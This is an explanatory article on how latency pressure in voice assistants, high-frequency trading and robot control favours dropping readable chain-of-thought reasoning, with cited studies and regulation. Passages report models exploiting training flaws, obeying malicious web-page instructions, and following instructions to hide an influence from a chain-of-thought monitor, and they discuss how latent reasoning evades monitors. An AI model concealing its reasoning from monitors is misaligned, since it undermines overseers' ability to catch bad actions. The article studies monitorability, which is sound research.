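# Which uses of AI most reward giving up readable reasoning for speed

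## What readable reasoning is and how much of it a deadline allows

Many AI systems built on language models write out their reasoning before they answer a question or take an action. This text, called the model's chain of thought, can run from a sentence to many pages. It makes models better at hard problems and gives the people responsible for them something to check. It also costs money and takes time, because the model has to write it first. An AI research assistant can spend ten minutes on this, but a voice assistant or a trading program usually cannot, so its developer has a reason to look for a system that doesn't write out its reasoning.

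Readable reasoning is reasoning in words that a person or a monitoring program can follow and that the model's decision depends on. This is narrower than a chain of thought, because a page of clear English with no bearing on the answer would not count. How strongly a use favors giving up readable reasoning depends on how short the deadline is, how long the reasoning would take to write, who would read it and when, and whether it would be legal to use a system without it. The deadline is the longest time that can pass between an input and an action before the action stops being useful.

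### Why models write things down

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the model converts all the text so far into long lists of numbers and passes them through a fixed stack of layers, which produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Easy and hard tokens go through the same number of layers, and even today's strongest models cannot solve a complex problem in one pass, as Hashim explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026).

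A model can get around the limit by writing out its intermediate steps. In an example from Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, a model looks for two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. It first writes 5 and 5, gets a product of 25, then goes back and tries 3 and 7. Each intermediate result becomes part of the input for later passes, which can build on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, explains that the written text is the only route by which information from a transformer's late layers gets back to the early ones. Nearly all leading models are transformers, so in those models any long enough run of dependent steps has to pass through the text. People can usually read that text because models learn from human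 writing and by default write in a similar way.

Overseers can therefore use a monitor, usually another language model, to read the chain of thought and flag anything suspicious. The system can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or pass it to a person. Models that exploited a flaw in their training, or obeyed malicious instructions on a web page, have often written in their chain of thought that they were doing so, in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack". However, OpenAI has hidden most of this text from users since o1, its first reasoning model, as Raschka points out, so the reader is normally the developer.

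Korbak and colleagues distinguish between long problems, which a model can't solve without writing down its reasoning, and short ones, where it may write its reasoning down only because it tends to. That tendency can change, for instance if training penalises length. This matters a good deal for fast uses, since a decision needed within half a second rarely involves a long problem.

### Whether the words are the reasons

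A chain of thought can read well and still leave out what decided the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that miscalculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 instead of 13, then uses 13 to calculate the perimeter without mentioning the correction, so the right figure came from somewhere other than the written steps. Models also follow hints in a question without mentioning them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), drawing on a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, reports that reasoning models mention such a hint less than 20% of the time when they rely on it.

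In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) gave seven reasoning models ordinary tasks, recorded their usual answers, and then repeated the tasks with one irrelevant detail added, such as a remark that an airline had been criticised for its labour practices. The detail appeared as a casual aside in one version, while in the other the user explicitly told the model to act on it and hide having done so. A monitor built on GPT-5 then read the reasoning after being told exactly which detail to look for.

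On everyday choices such as booking a flight, the monitor caught the influence in 62% of the changed answers when the model was told to hide it, but in only 16% when the detail was an aside. The model's orders appeared in its reasoning, while the aside mostly did not. Adding an instruction to focus on practical factors like price and timing, which a well-meaning developer might easily do, cut the 16% to 5% while barely reducing the number of changed answers. In ratings of medical triage cases, an instruction to stick to the substance similarly cut detection from 42% to 5%. Coding was the exception, as the monitor caught the influence 93% of the time when an aside moved a model to a different software library.

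The researchers made the detail harder to use by splitting the fact about the airline into a chain: one company operates the airline, a second does that company's ground handling, and the second company paid a fine for withholding overtime. The model had to trace these links to be influenced by the fact, and the tracing showed up in its text. Detection on these cases rose from 12% to 51%. Most of the models needed six links before they had to write anything down, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed fifteen. So the text shows the reasoning a model couldn't do without writing it down, and stronger models need to write down less. The models are about a year old, and for the Claude models the monitor saw only the summaries Anthropic supplies. A monitor with access to a model's internals might do better.

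Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, makes the stronger claim that reasoning happens mainly in the model's internal states and that the text shows only part of it. Rival views attribute the reasoning to the written words themselves or to extra computation in any form. Wang's evidence includes experiments in which researchers could tell from a model's internal states whether its answer would be correct before the text reached that answer, and others in which adjusting a few internal features improved accuracy with no written steps. Wang acknowledges that few of these studies gave the competing methods equal computing time, and that the text matters more where a task forces explicit steps.

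A monitor can work with an incomplete account of the computation if the text includes the step that would reveal a bad decision. On long tasks, the text often does. But a model can usually make quick judgements in a single pass, without writing out any steps, so fitting a sentence of reasoning into a short deadline may add very little oversight.

### Doing without the words

The simplest way to save time is to have the model answer immediately. This lowers accuracy on long problems, though written steps do not always help much. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, found that telling a reasoning model to think step by step added 20% to 80% to its response time for marginal gains. A model that answers immediately also still does computation that it does not write out. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning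 is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, put meaningless filler between question and answer, such as a run of numbers or a list of animals, and used the same filler for every question. Across 13 leading models, this raised accuracy on simple synthetic tasks by up to 13 percentage points. The filler held no information about the problem, so the gain came from computation inside the model. The effect was inconsistent (no filler helped Qwen3-235B with multi-step arithmetic) and much smaller than that of a real chain of thought.

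Latent reasoning, which researchers sometimes call neuralese, keeps the intermediate steps but leaves them as numbers. In Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues published in 2024, the model uses its last internal state directly as the next input instead of choosing a word. This is appealing because a vector of thousands of numbers can hold far more information than a single token.

Recurrent depth is a milder version, in which the model runs the same layers several times before it writes the next token. Raschka describes a small open model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, that sends its input through 22 layers twice, for 44 steps, and another, ByteDance's Ouro, that uses 48 layers four times, for 192. Looping saves memory because the model stores each layer once, but a second pass takes about as much computation as a second set of layers would. For someone with a deadline, recurrent depth helps only if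 it lets the model write fewer tokens. Such a model can still produce a chain of thought, and Raschka doubts that looping by itself hides much. The important measure is opaque serial depth, the number of steps in a row a model can take without writing anything readable. It became a public controversy in September 2026 after reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth.

A developer can also train on reasoning text that the finished model never produces. In 2024, Deng and colleagues trained a model on worked solutions and gradually deleted the steps until it went directly from question to answer. It got more than half of a set of school-level maths problems right this way. People can read the training text, but they can't learn from it why the model gave a particular answer.

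The June 2026 study *Think Fast* measured how long a task models can complete without written steps, based on the time a person would need. Its several dozen benchmarks run from arithmetic and sudoku to competition maths and coding, with an estimate of that time for each problem. The model has to answer immediately, on most of the benchmarks with a single token. A curve fitted to the results gives the length of task that the model gets right half the time. For GPT-5.5 this was about three minutes, with a very wide margin of error, from 50 seconds to just over an hour. Its accuracy varied widely between benchmarks, from 100% on arithmetic to 64% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 25% on sudoku. GPT-6 Astra is now too capable for the suite to measure well, and rough estimates for it range from eight minutes to an hour. Rohan Subramani found it much better than the earlier GPT-5.6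 Sol at linking several facts without writing out the steps.

Most half-second decisions need far less than three minutes of human thought. So in the fastest uses, a developer may lose little accuracy by dropping the chain of thought, which makes dropping it more tempting.

### Four kinds of record

A system without a chain of thought still leaves different kinds of records, which are easy to confuse. One example is a voice assistant that cancels a customer's order.

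- It may write its reasoning before the act: the caller has two orders, mentioned Tuesday, and so means the second. A monitor that reads this in time can stop the cancellation.
- It may write reasoning in parallel, with one model talking or acting while another works the problem through in text. A monitor can correct what comes next, though anything the faster model has already done is done, and the text gives the slower model's reasons.
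- It may give an after-the-fact explanation, when someone asks later why it cancelled the order. The answer can be fluent and sensible and have nothing to do with the cause.
- It may keep an action log of what it heard, what it did and which settings were in force, with no reasoning at all.

The log is the most basic of these, but it is useful. An investigator who has the inputs and settings, and access to the same model, can change one detail and run the case again. Duzan and Cooper Stickland showed this way that their nudges had changed the answers, including in the many cases where the chain of thought gave no sign of it. But a log helps only after the action. To stop a bad action, someone needs the reasoning beforehand, and that takes time.

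### Counting the tokens

A rough formula gives the amount of reasoning that fits:

affordable tokens = (deadline − fixed processing time) × tokens per second

The fixed processing time covers steps that happen whether or not the model reasons, such as moving the input over a network, reading it and starting the output. Suppose a voice assistant has to begin its reply within 500 milliseconds and fixed processing takes 200. The model then has 300 milliseconds to reason. At 100 tokens per second it can write 30 tokens in that time, about one sentence, and at 1,000 tokens per second it can write 300, a paragraph or two. For comparison, Duzan and Cooper Stickland allowed their Claude models up to 10,000 tokens of thinking, which would take 100 seconds at the slower speed and 10 at the faster.

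The formula overestimates the token budget when a monitor has to approve the reasoning before the assistant speaks, because the monitor uses part of the same half second. If the monitor needs 100 milliseconds, the budget drops to 20 tokens at the slower speed and 200 at the faster.

Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect or predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning and actions. The monitorability tax is the speed, money or performance that a developer or user gives up to keep a system open to this kind of checking. For voice systems, money is the smaller part of the tax. OpenAI's speech model GPT-Realtime-2 launched at $24 per million tokens of text output, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, a trade report from May 2026. If reasoning is billed at that rate, 300 tokens cost less than a cent.

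### The voice assistant

The half-second deadline is already more lenient than human conversation, where people usually reply faster. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers and colleagues, 2009) timed the gap between speakers in ten languages and found that speakers of all ten tend to keep silences short. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* reports the study's average gap as 208 milliseconds, with averages for individual languages ranging from 7 in Japanese to 469 in Danish. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* gives the English average as 236. *Human turn-taking development* cites a later study of 24 languages that found an average of 59 milliseconds.

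With a deadline of 208 milliseconds and the same 200 milliseconds of fixed work, the formula leaves 8 milliseconds for reasoning. That is enough for less than one token at 100 tokens per second, or 8 tokens at 1,000. An assistant that waited for silence before it started thinking could not reason in words and still reply as quickly as a person.

People also need more time to prepare a reply than the short gap between speakers allows. Finding a word and preparing to say it takes 600 milliseconds or more, according to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*, so people reply in time only by planning what to say while the other speaker is still talking.

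Speech models on the market are mostly slower than the half-second target. The research firm Artificial Analysis measures how long each takes to produce its first sound, and also scores the models on spoken reasoning questions. These are some of the December 2026 figures from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*:

| Model and reasoning setting | Seconds to first audio | Reasoning score |
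|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Live, high | 0.39 | 98.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal | 0.96 | 71.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high | 2.99 | 96.6% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal | 1.12 | 71.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, high | 1.14 | 96.6% |
| GPT-Live-1, with Sol, low | 1.24 | 89.0% |
| GPT-Live-1, with Astra, medium | 1.34 | 90.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Live shows the trade-off most clearly, gaining 25 points of accuracy for two extra seconds of delay. In other models, the added delay seems to be shrinking. In May, *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reported a delay of 2.33 seconds for GPT-Realtime-2 on its high setting. By December that had fallen to 1.14 seconds, almost the same as on minimal. Google announced Gemini 4 Live on 2 December, and Li and Crew (2026) promise faster audio in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*. The model beats the half-second target with nearly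 the best accuracy on the list.

Readable reasoning and speed may still conflict, because a model can start speaking before it has an answer. GPT-Realtime-2 can open with "let me check that" and reason while the phrase plays. And if Gemini 4 Live also needs 200 milliseconds for fixed work, a first sound at 0.39 seconds leaves time for 19 tokens beforehand at 100 tokens per second, or 190 at 1,000.

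OpenAI's GPT-Live, released in July 2026, splits the work between two models. One listens and speaks at the same time, and decides many times a second whether to talk, wait or interrupt. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how this model passes harder questions to a larger one in the background while keeping the conversation going. This parallel reasoning gives a developer a chain of thought to monitor for the difficult part of the work, but that chain of thought doesn't include the quick decisions about what to say in the meantime. OpenAI's live safeguards for those decisions act on the output, and can steer the model to a safer response or end the call.

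Background work also has a time limit. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, count the larger model's work as part of the time a user will tolerate, and say they adjusted its reasoning effort and output limits to get results sooner. Their article also shows that producing an action log takes some work. Speakers overlap in live conversation, so the server has to determine who said what, and it keeps a provisional version of the exchange until it can settle on a final transcript.

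Customers seem to reward speed. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) describes a test in which paid participants talked to two unnamed speech models and chose the one they preferred. Preference generally rose as the delay fell. The favourite, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on its minimal setting, completed only 74.6% of its tasks, against 94.7% for the most reliable model. Speed isn't the only factor, since Gemini 4 Live ranks well below that same model with listeners on the December leaderboard, despite answering in less than half the time. Still, these results give developers a reason not to add a pause for reasoning.

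Faster inference chips, the hardware that runs a finished model, ease this by raising the last term in the formula. Ten times the speed turns 30 tokens into 300. Faster chips don't shorten the fixed processing time, so a deadline of 200 milliseconds or less stays out of reach here at any speed. People also can't read 300 tokens in a third of a second, so only another program can read the reasoning and step in before the assistant speaks.

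The benefit of faster chips also depends on what sets the deadline. Callers will wait about as long as they do now, so a faster chip lets the model write out more reasoning before it replies. But when the reward goes to whoever acts first, a competitor can buy the same chip, skip the reasoning and still act sooner.

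## Electronic trading, where deadlines are measured in microseconds

In electronic trading, the profit often goes to the firm whose order reaches the exchange first, so each firm's deadline depends on how fast its competitors are. Firms commonly measured this race in milliseconds around 2011, and in microseconds (millionths of a second) or sometimes nanoseconds ten years later. No language model can write a word that quickly, so the fastest trading programs do not use language models.

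### How a latency race works

A firm that wants to sell a share at £10.00 posts a quote on an exchange, and the quote stands until someone accepts it or the firm cancels it. Suppose news or a price change in another market then makes the share worth £10.02. The quote is now stale, and anyone who buys at £10.00 gains 2p a share. Other firms rush to buy while the firm that posted the quote rushes to cancel. This is a latency race, and traders call a successful purchase at the old price sniping.

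Races start constantly because many prices move together. A jump in S&P 500 futures in Chicago makes quotes stale for related funds and futures around the world. In 2021 the US also had 16 stock exchanges and more than 50 other venues trading the same shares, so a price change on one could start a race on all the others.

The competing trading firms all have the same public information, and the right response to it is obvious. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blame the race on the design of the exchange, which processes orders one at a time in the order they arrive. Even if several firms see the news at the same instant and own identical equipment, one of them will be first and take the profit. Firms that post quotes expect to lose money in these races, so they offer slightly worse prices, and investors pay the difference.

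### What the London messages showed

Ordinary market data records the winner of a race but not the losers, because a failed order never changes the list of quotes. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead uses the London Stock Exchange's full message records, which the UK's financial regulator had the power to demand. The records cover the 350 largest UK-listed companies over 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages, including every notice to a firm that it was too late.

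The researchers counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share at the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. They set this limit by adding the exchange's processing time to 29 microseconds, the fastest reaction they observed, and capping the total at 500 microseconds.

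A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, though the average margin was 79 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the losing message had reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the day for an average FTSE 100 share but accounted for 22% of the value traded. Six firms won 82% of the races.

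The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races together cost about £42 for every £1 million traded. That comes to about £60 million a year in the UK and, if other countries' stock markets are similar, about $5 billion worldwide. The global figure is a rough extrapolation, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

Here is how those times compare with the time a language model needs to write one token:

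| Event | Microseconds |
|---|---|
| Winner's lead in the most common kind of race | 5–10 |
| Fastest reaction observed in London | 29 |
| Winner's lead in the average race | 79 |
| One token at 1,000 tokens per second | 1,000 |
| One token at 100 tokens per second | 10,000 |

Even at the higher speed, a single token takes at least 100 times as long as the usual winning margin. A model would have to write about 34,000 tokens per second to produce one token in 29 microseconds, and that would leave no time to read the input or send the order. The London figures are more than ten years old, and the race has probably become faster since.

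### Where trading firms use words

The reward for speed in electronic trading is extreme, but the fastest trading code has never used a chain of thought, so there is almost no readable reasoning to give up. In *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*, McMurray describes how firms build their trading rules into programmable chips and use separate banks of graphics processors for machine learning, including training their own language models.

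Financial firms use language models further from the exchange, for research, management and reading news. Mannix (2026), in *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants*, reports that models are now good enough at mathematics that they could plausibly help research trading strategies. According to Lipsky (2026), in *How Quoniam boosted its sentiment strategy by adding an LLM*, the asset manager Quoniam added a model to a strategy that trades on the tone of news, and the new system scores the forward-looking parts, which are more informative. Robinson (2026), in *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases*, describes AI that suggests research questions at the investment firm Bridgewater and flags internal projects heading for trouble at Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. None of this work has to finish within microseconds, and a person can read the reasoning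 before the firm acts on it.

Some trades fall between these two layers, where a few seconds matter but microseconds don't. A language model could write out some reasoning before these trades, but that would delay them. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents, concludes that slow, multi-step reasoning gives better decisions, but that a faster and slightly less accurate system can earn more when opportunities are brief. It describes two compromises: a cascade, in which a fast model handles routine trades and passes hard ones to a slower model that reasons, and distillation, which compresses a large reasoning model into a smaller, faster one. A cascade gives an overseer reasoning for the hard trades only, while a distilled model gives it only if the developer trains the model to write out its steps and not just its answers.

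In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the value of speed in a simulated market built from one day of second-by-second prices for Nvidia and Amazon shares. When a large enough gap opened between buying and selling prices, several versions of the open model Qwen2.5 had to decide whether to trade, and the faster ones got better prices. The versions differed in size and in how coarsely they rounded their internal numbers. Coarser rounding makes a model faster but less accurate.

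| Model size (parameters) | Time per decision | Return for the day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, lightly compressed | 713 ms | 26.5% |
| 14 billion, standard compression | 801 ms | 23.1% |
| 14 billion, uncompressed | 1,302 ms | 17.2% |
| 7 billion, uncompressed | 619 ms | −3.3% |
| 7 billion, lightly compressed | 386 ms | −7.3% |

Returns that high in a day reflect a generous simulation, so the ranking matters more than the amounts. The larger model made money at every speed in the table. The smaller one lost money, and lost more when it was made faster. Compressing the larger model further, which cut its response time to 558 milliseconds, eliminated its return. So when decisions take around a second, judgement can matter more than speed. However, Kang and colleagues made the models faster by rounding numbers, and did not compare models with and without written reasoning.

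Some newer systems do part of their work without text. *Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making* (2026) presents a trading agent that looks up similar past situations before it decides. It compares lists of market indicators instead of searching by the meaning of text, which cut the time per search from about 3.1 seconds to 0.006 seconds. Its predictions of price direction also improved by 2 to 11 percentage points across five assets. The change affects the agent's memory, not its reasoning, but it shows that a method that doesn't use words can be both faster and more accurate. When it is both, a firm has no reason to keep the slower method.

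JPMorgan is setting up a team for high-frequency and somewhat slower trading under Xi Chen, a professor at New York University, according to McMurray (2026), *JPMorgan is hiring high-frequency traders for a new 'AI Markets Lab'*. The lab is building large models for market making (continuously quoting prices to buy and sell), including time-series models, according to a brief trade report by Blake (2026), *How JPMorgan's New AI Lab Aims to Cut Trading Latency*. A time-series model predicts the next numbers in a sequence, such as a series of prices, so it writes no chain of thought. If such models take over decisions that a language model might otherwise have made, fewer trading decisions will come with readable reasoning, even if no one removes that reasoning from a language model.

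### Limits instead of reasons

The main US and EU rules on automated trading require a firm to limit what its program can do and to have people who can stop it, but they do not require the firm to explain why the program placed an order.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the country's stock markets, introduced Rule 15c3-5 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). The rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade through them. Its text, *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, requires a broker's systems to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an implausible price or size, or look like duplicates. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The broker must keep a written description of its controls and review them every year, and its chief executive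 must certify that they comply.

The EU's version, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 19 July 2016 (RTS 6), is more detailed. It requires a firm to test a trading algorithm before using it and to record who changed the software, when, how and with whose approval. The firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once, which the regulation calls "kill functionality", and to trace each order to the algorithm and the trader or client behind it. If a strategy repeats itself too many times, the system must shut it off until a designated person turns it back on. Staff must also receive an alert within five seconds of a suspicious event. More than 60,000 average-length races could run one after another in that time, so the alert can only limit damage that has already begun, and the automatic limits have to catch the first bad order.

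The 2012 failure at Knight Capital, a US broker, shows what happens without those limits. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signaled when a Power Peg order was complete, and never retested the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had activated Power Peg, but a technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers.

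On 1 August, orders carrying that switch reached the eighth server and activated the old function, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) reports that 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those as well. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake. It lost more than $460 million, which nearly bankrupted it, and paid a $12 million penalty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

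Simple controls could have stopped this. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the system sending the orders. It also didn't compare the orders leaving the router with the ones coming in. The SEC found that both failures broke Rule 15c3-5, which was already in force. It also found that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the episode.

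A chain of thought would have added nothing, because the router followed fixed instructions and had no reasoning to write down. But Knight did have readable warnings, in 97 emails that an internal system sent to staff with the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails started at about 8:01 that morning, well before the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not set them up as alerts and staff did not generally read them. A firm that kept a language model's reasoning would face the same problem unless it assigned a person or program to read it.

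Limits work less well against an algorithm that manipulates prices using orders of normal size, because it could pass every check at the exchange. To catch this kind of manipulation, RTS 6 requires software that searches a firm's orders for signs of it and can raise alerts by the start of the next trading day. If a language model devised the strategy, its reasoning might reveal the intent to manipulate much earlier, while the strategy was still in the research layer. RTS 6 requires firms to record changes to the software, but not the reasoning behind them.

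The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, took up AI this year, but firms can still use trading models with no readable reasoning as long as their controls work. RTS 6 never mentions AI. On 26 February, ESMA (2026) announced a briefing for national regulators that covers testing, governance, outsourcing and limits on orders, and touches on AI because so many trading firms now use it. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*, explains that the briefing isn't binding, but that ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in their annual self-assessments.

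### Removing the reward for speed

Exchanges could also change the rules of the race by holding frequent batch auctions, as Budish and colleagues propose. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then make all the trades in that batch at the one price where buyers and sellers match. When a quote goes stale, its owner has until the end of the interval to cancel it. If the owner doesn't, the firms that want to buy have to outbid each other, so most of the gain goes to the seller instead of the fastest buyer.

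A small lead in speed would then rarely matter. Suppose one firm reacts 10 microseconds sooner than another. In an auction every 100,000 microseconds, the lead helps only if the news arrives so late that the faster firm makes the cutoff and the slower one misses it:

10 ÷ 100,000 = 1 in 10,000

With batching, a firm that now spends a fortune to gain those 10 microseconds would have little reason to do so. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim also argue that batching would make markets less prone to small flash crashes, since continuous trading rests on the implicit assumption that computers are infinitely fast.

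Speed bumps are a smaller change. IEX, a US stock exchange, sends incoming orders through a long coil of fibre that delays them by 350 microseconds. Everyone faces the same delay, so it doesn't change who comes first, but it gives IEX time to update certain orders whose prices track the wider market before anyone can trade at their old prices. Ordinary fixed-price quotes don't get this protection. An exchange can protect those by delaying purchases but not cancellations, but then a firm can also withdraw its price just as a genuine investor tries to accept it. The Chicago Stock Exchange proposed a speed bump in 2016, a year after IEX, and Cboe EDGA, ICE Futures and the London Metal Exchange followed in 2019.

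One objection is that the problem is too small to justify rebuilding the market. A lobbyist for high-frequency traders called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth", and electronic trading as a whole has made investing cheaper. Aquilina and colleagues agree that ordinary households needn't worry about the cost, but they calculate that ending the races would cut what investors pay to trade immediately by 17%, a meaningful saving for large funds. They based this figure on London data, not on results from an exchange that had made the switch, so the real saving could differ. An exchange that switched alone would also have to compete with others that still traded continuously.

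Exchanges also have a financial reason to keep the race going. They earn more from selling data and speed than from trading fees, according to a16z crypto's *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*, a summary of one of Budish's talks. An exchange that made speed worthless would lose part of its income. Regulators could force the change, but as of 2021 they had not broadly agreed on whether to intervene.

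Neither reform would give a language model time to explain a trade. A model generating 1,000 tokens per second would produce about a third of a token during IEX's delay. It would produce 100 tokens in the tenth of a second between batch auctions if reading the input and sending the order took no time, but the fastest model in the table from Kang and colleagues needed almost four times that long to decide. Batch auctions would, however, allow time for better automatic checks. A firm that spends 10 milliseconds checking an order today will lose the race, but with an auction every 100 milliseconds, those checks would make it miss the cutoff only about one time in ten.

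## Robots that act before they can finish a sentence of reasoning

How quickly a robot must act depends on its task, not on how fast its competitors are. Its camera images go out of date as it moves, so it has to take new ones and choose new movements often enough to cope when a cup slips or a person reaches across the table. The time between updates can be a tenth of a second or ten seconds. A language model can usually write at least a few words in that time, so developers can choose whether to keep its reasoning readable.

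### The control loop

A growing number of robots run on a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and outputs movements. Many of these models have two parts. The backbone is a language model that also processes images, and the action expert is a smaller network that turns the backbone's internal state into movements. They work in a loop:

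1. The cameras take new images, and sensors measure the position of the arm.
2. The backbone processes the images, the instruction and the arm's position.
3. The action expert produces an action chunk, a short series of commands for the joints and gripper.
4. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, and the loop starts again.

*TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot arm on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks. The arm carried out commands in chunks of five, at 20 commands per second, so it needed a new chunk every 250 milliseconds. A longer chunk gives the model more time to compute, but the robot then works from an older picture. An arm moving at 25 centimetres per second travels 2 centimetres during an 83-millisecond calculation and 80 centimetres during a 3.2-second one.

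Processing the images and producing the movements took 147 of those 250 milliseconds on an H100, a data-centre chip. That leaves 103 milliseconds for reasoning, enough for 10 tokens at 100 tokens per second or 103 at 1,000. Reasoning for LIBERO is typically about 50 words long. In one example, the stove is off and its knob is within reach, so the robot should turn on the stove before it moves the pot. Reasoning of that length fits only at the higher speed and leaves little time for a monitor, though faster chips would help.

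### What the words cost

The cleanest measurements compare versions of one model. In *DualCoT-VLA*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) timed three versions with the same backbone and action expert on one H100 GPU. The version without reasoning took 76.2 milliseconds per step, the one that reasoned without words took 83.2, and the one that wrote out its reasoning took 3,178.5. Over a 30-step task, a robot would wait about 95 seconds for the version that writes out its reasoning and 2.5 seconds for the one that reasons without words.

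The wordless version is fast because the backbone does all its reasoning in one pass, filling 20 extra input positions, 16 for the layout of the scene and 4 for the plan. During training, a small language model had to reconstruct a written plan from the four plan positions, which forced the backbone to store the plan there. The robot doesn't run that language model when it acts, but a developer can use it to turn the plan back into text. Adding the hidden reasoning raised success on LIBERO from 96.5% to 98.8%.

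Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualThink-VLA*, report a larger gap on a benchmark called BridgeData V2, 8.377 seconds per step against 0.367. The slower figure belongs to ECoT, a separate model that writes long reasoning, so other differences between the models may explain part of the gap. In a closer comparison, they gave one robot model the same kinds of visual evidence in different forms. Averaged over five groups of tasks, the results were:

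| Form of evidence | Seconds per step | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.343 | 75.6% |
| Text | 1.428 | 87.2% |
| Internal vectors | 0.395 | 90.1% |

Text therefore made each step about three and a half times slower than vectors did, not 23 times. A small part of VisualThink-VLA's process can also be inspected. At each step it chooses among four kinds of evidence: where objects are, where their edges are, what has moved and how objects relate to each other. An overseer can see which kinds it chose. They can tell, for example, that the model relied on motion as the gripper closed, but not what it concluded from that motion.

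The wordless methods are often more accurate as well as faster. In *Latent Reasoning VLA*, Bai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) started with written reasoning and gradually replaced it with internal vectors during training. On a simulated test of four tasks, the model succeeded 55.2% of the time with no reasoning, 58.3% with written reasoning and 64.6% with the same kind of reasoning in vectors. Adding hidden predictions of what the camera would see next raised this to 68.8%. The test had only 96 trials, so the gap between no reasoning and written reasoning was three successes. The finished model, LaRA-VLA, writes no text and takes 135 milliseconds, compared with 4,434 for ECoT.

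Bai and colleagues argue that reasoning helps because it breaks a task into structured steps, and that the steps don't have to be in words. Words can also be too imprecise for the task. A readable phrase like "left of the plate" doesn't specify where a gripper should close.

### Six vectors in place of 250 tokens

Huang, Man and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-ThinkAct*, tried to keep a way of reading the hidden reasoning. They started from ThinkAct, an earlier robot model that writes about 250 tokens before it acts, and trained a new model to do the same work with six internal vectors. The training went as follows:

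1. A teacher model writes five attempts at reasoning about each situation. A scoring system rates them, partly on whether the planned movement reaches the goal, and the researchers keep the best and worst.
2. A student model looks at the same situation and produces six vectors instead of text.
3. A small language model, called the verbalizer, learns to turn the six vectors into the teacher's best reasoning.
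4. The researchers then freeze the verbalizer and adjust the student, so that its vectors make the best attempt more likely to come out of the verbalizer and the worst attempt less likely.
5. Throughout steps 3 and 4, the student also learns to match the teacher's internal state at the point where the teacher gives its planned path. It marks five points along that path at once, where the teacher needs 60 to 70 tokens to write them out.
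6. A separate action model learns from robot demonstrations to turn the student's internal plan into movements.

The new model, with 3 billion parameters, took 805 milliseconds per step. The largest ThinkAct, with 7 billion, took 7,513 milliseconds, so the new model took 89.3% less time. It took 86% less time than a ThinkAct of its own size and also succeeded more often on LIBERO, 89.7% of the time compared with 83.1%.

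Shortening the reasoning text worked less well than replacing it with vectors. On three sets of questions about physical tasks, the teacher averaged 49.8 with its full reasoning and 46.3 when limited to six tokens, slightly worse than with no reasoning. The student scored about 53 with six vectors, which can hold far more of a plan than six tokens can.

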